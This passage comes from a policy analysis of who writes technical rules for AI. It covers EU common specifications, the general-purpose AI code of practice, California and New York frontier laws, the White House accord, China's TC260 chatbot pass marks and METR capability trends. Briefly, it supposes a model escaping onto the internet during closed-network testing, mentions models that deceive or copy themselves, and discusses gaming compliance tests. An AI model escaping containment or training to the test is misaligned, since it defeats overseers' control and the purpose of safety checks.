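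Common specifications are an awkward solution. The Swedish agency points out that the Commission could leave ISO and IEC material out of its texts, which would weaken Europe's links with other markets, or reproduce it without payment and risk further lawsuits. Copyright protects the wording of a standard but not the method it describes, so the Commission could instead require the same formula for false matches in its own words. This would be easy for a two-page test method but slow and risky for a 200-page standard, because a small change in wording could change what a laboratory has to do. The Commission would also have to repeat the work whenever ISO revised the original.

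The dispute was still affecting legislation in 2026. In June, EU negotiators wrote a special power into Omnibus IV for cases where international bodies don't cooperate. In October, according to EUbusiness, the Commission proposed to write free access into law and set up online repositories for the texts. Adach still listed access and the use of international standards among the system's unsolved problems. The small-business groups warn that free access will create extra costs for parts of the system, and they don't want these covered with money that helps small firms take part. Someone has to replace the revenue from lost sales. The EU could pay ISO and IEC for a licence, which would probably cost less than rewriting their standards, but ISO and IEC would have a strong bargaining position.

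The dispute matters less for the AI Act than for machinery or electrical goods, because JTC 21 is writing most of the Act's central standards itself. It could still cause problems where those standards rely on an ISO text for definitions or test methods.

### Doing the work twice

Even without the copyright dispute, a company might adapt to a common specification and then have to adapt again when a harmonised standard replaces it. This risk comes mainly from the Commission's duty to repeal its own specification at that point, a safeguard that industry supports.

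Suppose the face-recognition company could spend €300,000 to redesign its tests around a common specification. It could then assess its own system and save €120,000 in outside fees on each new version, recovering its money with the third. If a harmonised standard with different tests replaced the specification after one version, the company would be €180,000 worse off than if it had paid for outside assessment, and it would have to pay for another redesign. If the standard kept the same tests, the company would go on saving €120,000 per version.

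The objection is therefore strong when the committee and the Commission work separately on different methods, but weak when one builds on the other's text. The Commission could reduce the cost by giving its draft to the committee, announcing how long a specification will last, or accepting old test results for a year or two after withdrawing one.

### Has the fallback become the normal route?

The Commission's 2025 proposal gave critics good reason to worry. It would have allowed common specifications where harmonised standards did not exist, were unavailable or were insufficient, or where the need was urgent. The Swedish agency found these conditions vague and noted that the proposal did not explicitly require the Commission to consider harmonised standards first. The industry associations asked lawmakers to copy the stricter wording of the EU's machinery law.

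They got most of what they wanted. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026) reports that Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 9 June 2026, which the member states' representatives confirmed on 26 June. Under the agreed text, as under the AI Act, the Commission must normally request a standard and wait for the request to fail before it can adopt common specifications. The preamble calls these specifications an "exceptional fall-back solution" and their use by manufacturers "purely voluntary". The table compares Article 41 of the AI Act with the two powers in the agreed regulation. All three powers are available only if the Official Journal cites no suitable standard and the Commission expects none within a reasonable period.

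| | AI Act, Article 41 | Omnibus IV, ordinary power | Omnibus IV, last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the Commission request a standard first? | Yes | Yes | No, but it must do so within six months afterwards |
| What has to go wrong? | Refusal, delay, a text that departs from the request, or weak protection of fundamental rights | Refusal, delay, a text that departs from the request, or one that fails the legal requirements | International bodies don't cooperate, and other measures don't solve the problem |
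| Who can ask for a correction? | A member state | A member state or Parliament | A member state or Parliament |
| When does the power end? | No end date | No end date | 48 months after the regulation enters into force |

Lawmakers put extra checks on the last-resort power. The Commission must write a report that explains why the situation is exceptional, which alternatives it tried and how a common specification would affect the single market. It may not adopt the draft if the committee of member states can't reach a majority for or against it. The preamble also asks the Commission to publish information about any outside contractors who help draft the text. This answers part of the complaint that nobody knows who writes these specifications, and it is more than CEN and CENELEC disclose about JTC 21.

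The Commission can use its last-resort power only where a relevant international standard exists but Europe can't adopt it. Those are the cases where the duty to build on international standards is strongest and the copyright problem is worst. The power may therefore be more useful for bringing ISO and IEC back to negotiations than for writing good specifications. It also doesn't cover AI systems under the AI Act, because Omnibus IV doesn't amend that Act.

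The power to write common specifications has spread much faster than its use. The European Commission (2025) counted more than 3,600 harmonised standards in use when it proposed Omnibus IV. By mid-2024, it had written only three sets of common specifications under the newest medical device laws. At that pace, it couldn't replace consensus standards. Its limited staff probably does more than any legal condition to keep it relying on them.

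Still, a single specification can matter a great deal to the companies it covers, and the Swedish agency thought in 2025 that the Commission had become more inclined to use its power. The critics had reason to insist on conditions, and negotiators could add them without much delay, reaching a deal about a year after the proposal.

### The October 2026 proposal

The Commission's proposal for a new Standardisation Regulation would allow interim documents and two other options between a full harmonised standard and a text written by the Commission.

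One option is to make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under conditions and safeguards. Another is to bring in more standards organisations where a need is urgent or highly specialised. For AI, the Commission might turn to a body that already has the right engineers instead of waiting for JTC 21 or starting from scratch.

The small-business groups have mixed feelings about these options. SMEunited's president, Davide Galli, said that citing technical specifications could give small firms a presumption of conformity sooner. But the groups want both common specifications and the new "designated" standards organisations used strictly as a last resort. They worry that adding routes would be faster for the Commission but would mean more meetings for everyone else. A small firm can perhaps send one expert to one committee, while a multinational can follow five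 organisations at once.

The groups also fear that the proposal would confine their EU-funded role to standards that the Commission requests, although small firms use many others. Their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) of 3 December repeats their call for stronger representation. The Commission says the proposal would strengthen the duty of standards organisations to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. The effect will depend mostly on funding, because groups that can't pay for an expert's time will benefit little from a right to attend committees.

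The proposal's clearer deadlines would make it easier to establish that a committee has failed, which industry may not like. The Commission could set a deadline that no committee could meet, giving itself grounds to write the specification. Member states vote on each request, which limits this danger, and the Commission's restraint over the late AI standards is also reassuring, at least on this point.

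Bonini (2026) reports in *Norme tecniche per le imprese* that the Commission expects the reform to save €300 million a year. That estimate covers the whole package, so it isn't evidence for common specifications in particular. Omnibus IV suggests that Parliament and the member states will tighten the proposal's conditions.

### How a British code became a European standard

The UK government has written a text first and then handed it to a consensus body. In October 2018 it published a code of practice for internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras, speakers and baby monitors. Many of these devices came with the same password on every unit, and attackers had used this to take over huge numbers of them. The voluntary code had 13 short guidelines. The first three were for manufacturers to avoid default passwords, give people a way to report security flaws, and keep software up to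 date.

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, turned the code into a technical specification by February 2019, four months later. In June 2020 it published a full European standard, EN 303 645, which expanded the 13 guidelines into nearly 70 detailed provisions. About half are compulsory for anyone who claims to meet the standard. Industry engineers filled in much of what the government's text had left open, such as what counts as a unique password.

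Parliament passed a law on the security of connected products in 2022. Its duties, which took effect on 29 April 2024, cover passwords, the reporting of flaws, and a statement of how long the manufacturer will provide security updates. A manufacturer that meets the corresponding clauses of EN 303 645 is treated as meeting the password duty, for example. The government wrote the first version, let a consensus body improve it, and then made a few parts mandatory.

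Other countries probably accepted the standard more readily than they would have accepted a British code. Singapore and Finland built security labels for connected devices on EN 303 645 and agreed to recognise each other's labels, and Germany later made a similar agreement with Singapore. ETSI publishes its standards for free, so these governments could refer to the text without the kind of dispute over access that arose with ISO and IEC.

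The route didn't produce a single standard for everyone. When the EU needed cybersecurity standards for radio equipment, CEN and CENELEC wrote a different series, EN 18031. The Commission cited it in January 2025 with restrictions, partly because some clauses let users go without a password. A device maker that sells in Britain and the EU therefore has to deal with two overlapping texts.

The subject was also unusually easy, because unique passwords cost little and no company stood to gain much from defeating the rule, as with the button batteries in the United States. More than five years passed between the code and the legal duties, even though ETSI had done its main work within 20 months. The slow part was deciding to make the rules compulsory, a decision a consensus body can't make for a government.

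The British government tried the same approach for AI in January 2025, with a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI systems. The code also has 13 principles, which cover a system from design to retirement and deal with threats such as poisoned training data. The government said from the start that it would take the code to ETSI. ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and a European standard, EN 304 223, about a year after the code.

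This is far quicker than the average harmonised standard, but the two kinds of document serve different purposes. EN 304 223 lists the kinds of protection that developers and operators should put in place. It does not provide the presumption of conformity that companies need under the AI Act, and it sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed. A committee would need much longer to agree on how much data poisoning a model must withstand than to agree that developers should test for it.

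### Zero drafts in the United States

The US measurement laboratory NIST began a similar experiment with AI standards in 2025. It collects ideas from companies, researchers and the public, and writes a "zero draft", a rough text that it offers to a private standards organisation. Members of that organisation can change anything in the draft before they adopt it under their usual rules. NIST chose subjects that many later standards would need, including how to test AI systems and how to document models and datasets.

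A zero draft gives a committee a common text at the start of its work, when each company has an interest in supplying its own. NIST sells no AI products, so it has less reason than a company to favour one method. Experts who don't have time to attend a committee for years can still send comments on a draft. Since a consensus body adopts the final text, a federal agency can use it without having to explain why it chose a government standard over a private one.

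The first results were modest. In 2025 NIST published an outline for a standard on testing and evaluation and a longer outline on documentation, and asked for comments on both. An outline can settle the order of topics and some of the vocabulary, but it leaves open the choices companies are likely to fight over, such as which tests a developer must run and what it must disclose.

NIST's approach also lacks the threat of a government rule that helped in the button-battery case. A committee that ignores or weakens a zero draft faces no consequence. NIST could publish the original as guidance, but only Congress or a regulator could make anyone follow it.

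The Commission could combine the two approaches by publishing a short draft on false matches, offering it to JTC 21, and saying that the text will become a common specification if no adequate standard arrives by a certain date. Because the Commission would own the draft, it could license it to the committee on condition that the finished standard stayed free to read. Companies that started early would also risk less, because the standard and the fallback would use the same tests unless the committee found a reason to change them.

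## How are frontier AI safety rules being written now?

No ordinary consensus body is writing the main safety rules for frontier AI. In the EU, independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote a code of practice in about nine months. California and New York make developers write and publish their own safety frameworks. Six companies have promised the White House that they will have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they will apparently write these themselves. China uses a state-led committee, TC260, whose tests for chatbots have exact pass marks.

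| | EU code of practice | California and New York | White House accord | China's TC260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Independent chairs, with the Commission organising the work | Each company, under duties that the legislature sets | Apparently the companies | A state-led committee that includes company experts |
| Time taken | 9 months | About 9 months for each law | 4 months from signing to minimum standards | 5 months from draft to technical document, then 14 to a national standard |
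| Legal force | A voluntary way to meet a binding duty | Companies must publish a framework; California also makes them follow it | None | Voluntary on paper, but regulators rely on it |
| Who accepted it | Most leading Western developers, but not Meta | Binding on all large developers; Anthropic backed California's law | Six companies | Companies that want to launch a public chatbot have little choice |
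| How it changes | The Commission organises a review | Companies revise their frameworks; legislatures amend the laws | Further talks with a White House task force | The committee writes a new text |

Suppose a company has trained a model that can find serious security flaws in widely used software. A bank could use it to repair its systems, and a criminal could use it to break in. A useful rule would specify what the company must test, how much of this ability is too much, and who can stop the release.

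### Nine months to write the EU code

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any such model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers. It doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. Article 56 leaves that detail to codes of practice, which were due by 2 May 2025.

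The Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to write the code. About 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others took part, starting with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. The process was still far quicker than the 3.1 years that committees need on average to draft a harmonised standard.

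The code was written quickly partly because the chairs controlled the text. Participants could comment on each draft but had no vote, so a company couldn't delay the code by holding out for its own version, as companies do in Farrell and Simcoe's model. It could only refuse to sign, which gave the chairs a good reason to listen to the largest developers. These developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and civil society groups complained about unequal access. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, praised the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", though critics could object to it on the same grounds.

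The chairs also saved time by leaving out the hardest part, key performance indicators that would have given regulators specific measures of compliance. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had none and said not to expect any in the final version. The chairs strengthened the reporting duties instead. The draft contained two commitments for all providers and 16 more for those whose models pose systemic risk. The final safety chapter has ten commitments.

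### What a company promises when it signs

A company that signs the safety chapter must write a safety framework and examine at least four kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

For the model that finds security flaws, the company would define risk tiers based on measurable capabilities. A low tier might cover finding common flaws with an expert's guidance, and a high one might cover breaking into a well-defended network without help. The company must test which tier the model has reached and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back.

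The company must normally also bring in qualified outside evaluators, and it sends the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. If the model is involved in a serious incident, the company must make a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The two-day deadline applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

These are substantial duties, but the company still chooses the tiers and decides how much risk to accept. Two companies with equally capable models could reach different decisions and both comply with the code. The AI Office sees the reasoning behind each decision and can challenge it, so the code works best if officials know enough to recognise a weak argument.

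### The rules the Commission could have imposed

Article 56 allowed the Commission to adopt common rules for these duties through an implementing act if the code was not finished by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office found it inadequate. Unlike the Commission's power to write common specifications under Article 41, this power didn't depend on a failed request to the standards organisations. The common rules would also have applied to every provider, including those that refused to sign a code.

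The Commission never used this power. The final code arrived three weeks before the deadline, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board judged it adequate on 1 August 2025. We can't tell how much the fallback sped up the work, because the chairs had a strong interest in finishing anyway. Still, the law set a fixed date for this fallback, which it did not do for the fallback on high-risk standards. The Commission must keep monitoring how well the code works, so it could arguably still use the power if it later found the code inadequate.

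The Commission would then have faced the problem that the chairs avoided, because a binding rule for all providers would probably need clearer limits than "acceptable" risk. It would also have had to defend those limits in court.

### Who signed, and what changed in August 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by the time the AI Act's duties for such models began on 2 August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

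Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the law. A provider that doesn't sign must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which sets no deadline for signing. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says regulators assume that companies following the code meet the law, but the Act gives no presumption of conformity for following a code.

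For the first year, the Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting a fine, it must take into account the company's commitments under the code. Four months later, there is little public evidence of how it uses these powers. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the rules.

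Lawmakers meant the code to serve until harmonised standards were ready, but the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. Harmonised standards take 4.4 years on average from request to citation, so even a request in January 2027 would probably not produce a usable standard until mid-2031. The code is therefore likely to remain the main technical rule for several generations of models. The Act directs the AI Office to encourage reviews of the code, particularly when new standards emerge, but a stricter version would bind signatories only if they accepted it.

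### California and New York make companies write their own

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law to deal with catastrophic risks from AI, according to the encyclopedia article *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

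The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they define thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, according to law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law also covers transparency reports, safety incidents and whistleblower protections, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains.

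SB 53 gives standards a small role. A company's framework must describe how it approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. The law doesn't name a standard or require a company to follow one. A company could probably comply by explaining that it had looked at the available standards and found none that suited its models.

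For the model that finds security flaws, the company might write that it will not release any model that can break into a well-defended network without help. The company sets this limit itself, but California law then requires the company to keep to it. If the company breaks its published framework, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that Wiener described the bill as making voluntary safety commitments legally enforceable.

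This could reward vague promises, because a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a precise limit. Publishing the frameworks partly counters this, since journalists, customers and rival companies can compare them. California's maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with worldwide revenue of $10 billion would be about $300 million.

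Anthropic supported the bill before it passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government. The request suggests that OpenAI minded separate state duties more than the content of the EU code, which is more demanding than the bill in several respects.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have required reasonable safety protocols and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites these provisions with approval. A court or regulator would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it to resemble California's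 law, and the rewrite removed the ban on risky releases.

When the New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The New York law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. If that office hires enough technical staff, New York could eventually check the quality of the frameworks as well as their existence.

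Under the state laws, companies' frameworks can change much faster than the legal definitions. A company in California must review its framework every year and can change it at any time, but it must publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. This keeps the technical content current, but it also lets a company relax a limit that has become inconvenient. A state department recommends changes to the definitions each year, but the legislature has to pass them, so the definitions may not change every year, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as "to be updated annually".

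If developers learn to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the model may fall below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations and not be covered until legislators act. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes a similar criticism and wants any federal law to let agencies start a formal standard-setting process and require companies to follow the resulting standards.

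### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary agreement for now. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the agreement with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It followed calls from developers to slow down and a series of security incidents, including a breach of the AI company Hugging Face that led to a lawsuit against OpenAI.

The accord's four points include internal controls on models, outside audits and review by an independent committee of each company's board. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump still opposes federal legislation, and Congress is deadlocked. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start".

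Meta signed the American text after refusing to sign the European one. Microsoft and Amazon signed the European code but aren't among the six signatories of the American text. A company's signature is weak evidence that a rule is good, since it is easy to make a promise when there are no consequences for breaking it.

The original accord had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

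The order is odd because an auditor that starts work on 1 January may spend a month without an agreed standard to check against, and the board committee might meet before the company has any experience of following one. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

### Who is writing the minimum standards?

The companies appear to be writing the standards themselves. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement: "The signatories committed to having in place minimum internal standards". This wording leaves open whether the six companies will agree on one text or each write their own.

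Companies' minimum standards could differ widely. Under the statement, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Suppose a model finds a way onto the internet while a company is testing its hacking skills on a closed network. One company's minimum standard might require software that cuts the connection within a minute, while another's might require staff to read the logs once a week. Both could truthfully report having a standard for monitoring access.

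The government will also still be studying the subject when the standards are due. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the task force, chaired by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days for its work. That period ends in mid-February. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". The companies may therefore settle their controls before the government has decided what it wants from them.

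The natural government body to write these rules would be CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI models, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). But nobody has announced a drafting role for it, and it is poorly placed to take one on. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its officials have also had to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

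These moves could give the people who negotiate with the companies easier access to technical advice. They could also make it harder for CAISI to publish findings that embarrass the White House, and outsiders can't use unpublished research to judge the companies' standards.

The companies could also draw shared text from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum has published reports on how developers test for dangerous capabilities and write safety frameworks, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The reports could count as "industry-consensus best practices" under SB 53 and would be a reasonable starting point for the accord's minimum standards.

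Unlike the usual consensus body, however, the Forum admits only frontier developers, not researchers, customers or people at risk from the models. Its reports mostly describe good practice and don't set limits that a member could fail to meet. Nvidia and SpaceX were not among its first six members, so a Forum document wouldn't automatically have the support of everyone who signed the accord.

### A private regulator for AI?

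The industry may get a more formal body. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that this body would also follow the Finra model. Clayton may let the industry set up such a body, according to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026).

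The model is FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA can act quickly and pays for its own experts, but it also has strong legal backing. Most brokers that deal with the public must join, the Securities and Exchange Commission approves most of its rules, and a broker it expels generally can't stay in business.

A similar body for AI could write better rules than six companies working separately, and it would have FINRA's industry expertise. Without a law, though, it would lack what makes FINRA's rules binding, because a developer could leave when a rule became expensive to follow and no public agency would have to approve the text. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that the regulator's effectiveness would depend on design choices that officials and companies were already making.

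Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that the country also needs a way to make AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. He has a good point about incentives. A committee of developers has a strong reason to prevent theft of its members' models, which hurts them directly, but much less reason to agree on a limit that would keep them all from releasing their best products.

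### A limit that the public can't read

The US government is itself writing one technical rule for frontier models. A June 2026 executive order directs national security agencies to build a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for access up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the procedure.

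This is the only one of the four American arrangements discussed so far in which a public authority, rather than the company, decides when a model is too capable at finding security flaws. Even then, crossing the threshold leads only to a request for early access. Participation is voluntary, and the order doesn't ban the model's release.

The director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it. The Federation objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake. It suggests that research centres that work for the government but take no money from AI developers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. This seems sensible because NIST once relied too heavily on the National Security Agency for its random-number generator.

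The test questions have to stay secret, like the test images for face recognition, but there is less reason to hide the general method and the rules on who gets early access. The White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. It had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* the following month, so companies that weren't involved could not read it to prepare.

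### China's exact pass marks

China published detailed tests much sooner, although they mostly cover a different kind of danger. Its rules on public generative AI services took effect in August 2023 but left much of the technical detail open. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published draft basic security requirements that October and the final technical document, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024.

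TC260 brings together companies, universities and research institutes, but it works under the state's standards administration and works closely with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Its texts are therefore closer to government-written specifications than to consensus standards, even though company engineers help write them.

TC260-003 lists 31 risks, which range from political content that the government forbids to discrimination, violations of privacy and unreliable answers. A provider must prepare at least 2,000 test questions that cover them. It then has to pass several tests, including these:

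| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Answers to a sample of at least 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the chatbot should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| Harmless questions that the chatbot should answer | At most 5% refused |

The last two limits cover opposite errors, so a chatbot that refused everything would pass the first and fail the second. By setting both limits, TC260 chose how to balance the two errors, a choice the EU code and the American state laws leave to the company.

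The pass marks are less strict than they look, because each provider writes its own test questions. Two chatbots with the same score may have faced tests of very different difficulty. Officials can reduce this problem by questioning a chatbot themselves before they let it launch.

The document is not formally a law, but a company that ignores it is unlikely to get permission to offer most chatbots to the public. The company must first complete a security assessment, which regulators judge against the document, and register with the authorities. Hundreds of services have registered, which shows that companies can meet the requirements but is little evidence that they agree with them.

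TC260 then turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. China published it in April 2025, 14 months after the technical document, and it took effect that November. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, whereas a standard on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025, is compulsory.

This sequence gave regulators a working text early and let the committee revise it before it became a formal standard. Britain did something similar when it gave its code for connected devices to ETSI. The EU and the United States could copy the sequence but might not match the speed, because companies there are freer to oppose a rule publicly and challenge it in court.

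The Chinese pass marks also offer little guidance on the model that finds security flaws. TC260-003 tells providers to pay attention to longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to write malicious software, but it sets no tests or limits for them. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control and misuse for weapons in more detail, but it also sets no pass marks. TC260-003's requirements apply to services for the public in China, so a developer that used a flaw-finding model only inside the company could avoid the tests.

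## Which frontier AI requirements should government write itself?

Governments should write the rules on incident reports, acceptable risk and emergency halts themselves, because these depend more on public decisions than on new science. They should also set minimum protection for model weights and independence rules for auditors, but leave much of the remaining detail to others. Tests for dangerous capabilities change too quickly to fix in law. In all six cases, waiting for a consensus body and failing to update a government rule both have drawbacks.

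### The cost of waiting

METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

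At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) during the t months it takes to draft a rule. The last column of the table uses the slower doubling time of 196 days that METR (2026) reported for 2019 to 2025.

| Drafting time | Comparable process | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | EU code of practice (about 9 months) | 2.8 | 7 times | 3 times |
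| 3 years | Drafting a harmonised standard | 10 | 1,024 times | 48 times |
| 6 years | Request to citation of a harmonised standard | 20 | About 1 million times | About 2,300 times |

If the faster trend held for three years, models would complete tasks that take a person almost 14 years of full-time work. After six years, the tasks would take a person about 14,000 years. This calculation isn't a forecast, because nobody has a software task that long or could time a person doing it.

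Small errors in the doubling time compound quickly. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A change that size matters little over a year, but a doubling time 10% longer would cut the six-year growth figure by more than 70%. The doublings also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

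METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A longer horizon doesn't translate directly into danger, which also depends on the task and who wants it done.

Even the slower rate in the table implies a 48-fold change in three years. A committee that bases its text on the evidence it had at the start would be writing about models that few people still use.

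### A government text ages too

A text that officials draft in ten months and then leave unchanged for five years relies, by the end, on evidence that is 70 months old. A standard that takes six years to write relies on evidence about that old on the day the Commission cites it. Cheit found that American agencies tended to write rules once and not revise them, so the government route is faster only if someone keeps revising the text.

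METR's own tests became outdated within months. METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026. In May it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, and in November it published results from harder ones. If a law had named the January tasks, the required test would have been unable to measure the strongest models reliably after little more than three months.

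### Broad duties or specific rules?

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to follow a named test protocol. Companies know what a specific rule requires and it is easy to enforce, but it can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. A broad principle lasts longer and leaves room for better safety methods, but officials have to judge each case.

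Schuett and colleagues would generally make a requirement specific only if experts understand the risk and know what behaviour reduces it. Specific requirements are also more useful when companies need legal certainty or have interests that differ from the public's. Who should write a requirement depends on who has the expertise, who can easily update the text, whose interests the writer serves, and whether a higher authority can correct mistakes.

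Frontier AI companies have commercial reasons to spend too little on safety, which favours detailed rules, but the risks are poorly understood, which favours broad ones. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with mostly broad duties, supervising companies closely and urgently building up regulators' expertise. The rules would become more detailed as good practice emerged. They also suggest that some regulators could work permanently in developers' offices.

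Schuett and colleagues conclude that legislators, regulators and standards bodies all know too little to fill in the detail of company policies for handling dangerous capabilities. This is a good argument against detailed government rules, but it doesn't support waiting for a consensus body. The alternative to a government text is then for the company to write its own, which officials can reject.

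That arrangement works only if the government hires enough supervisors. Without them, a broad duty provides neither a clear rule nor real oversight, and a crude specific rule may protect people better. Schuett and colleagues partly allow for this, saying that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if their assumptions turn out to be wrong.

### Training to the test

Developers can also game a specific rule. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and to control their exhaust fully only during the test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

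An AI developer can get a similar result without meaning to cheat. Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse 95% of a published list of questions about making weapons. Training on the list would raise the score, but the model might still answer the same questions when they are reworded. It might also begin to refuse ordinary chemistry questions.

In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) describe specification overfitting as a system focusing too narrowly on a specified measure, at the expense of the wider goal or its general performance. They surveyed 74 research papers that measured an additional property, such as fairness or robustness. In 62, the researchers also tried to improve the score on that property, but only 48 papers examined how this affected other measures. Most of the papers, 59, gave no advice on how developers should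 use the measure.

Roth and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes every requirement has an accurate metric, and that changing a system to meet that metric won't make the system worse overall. Either assumption can be wrong, whether a committee or a government writes the metric. Making the metric legally binding increases the risk because companies then have more to gain from passing the test.

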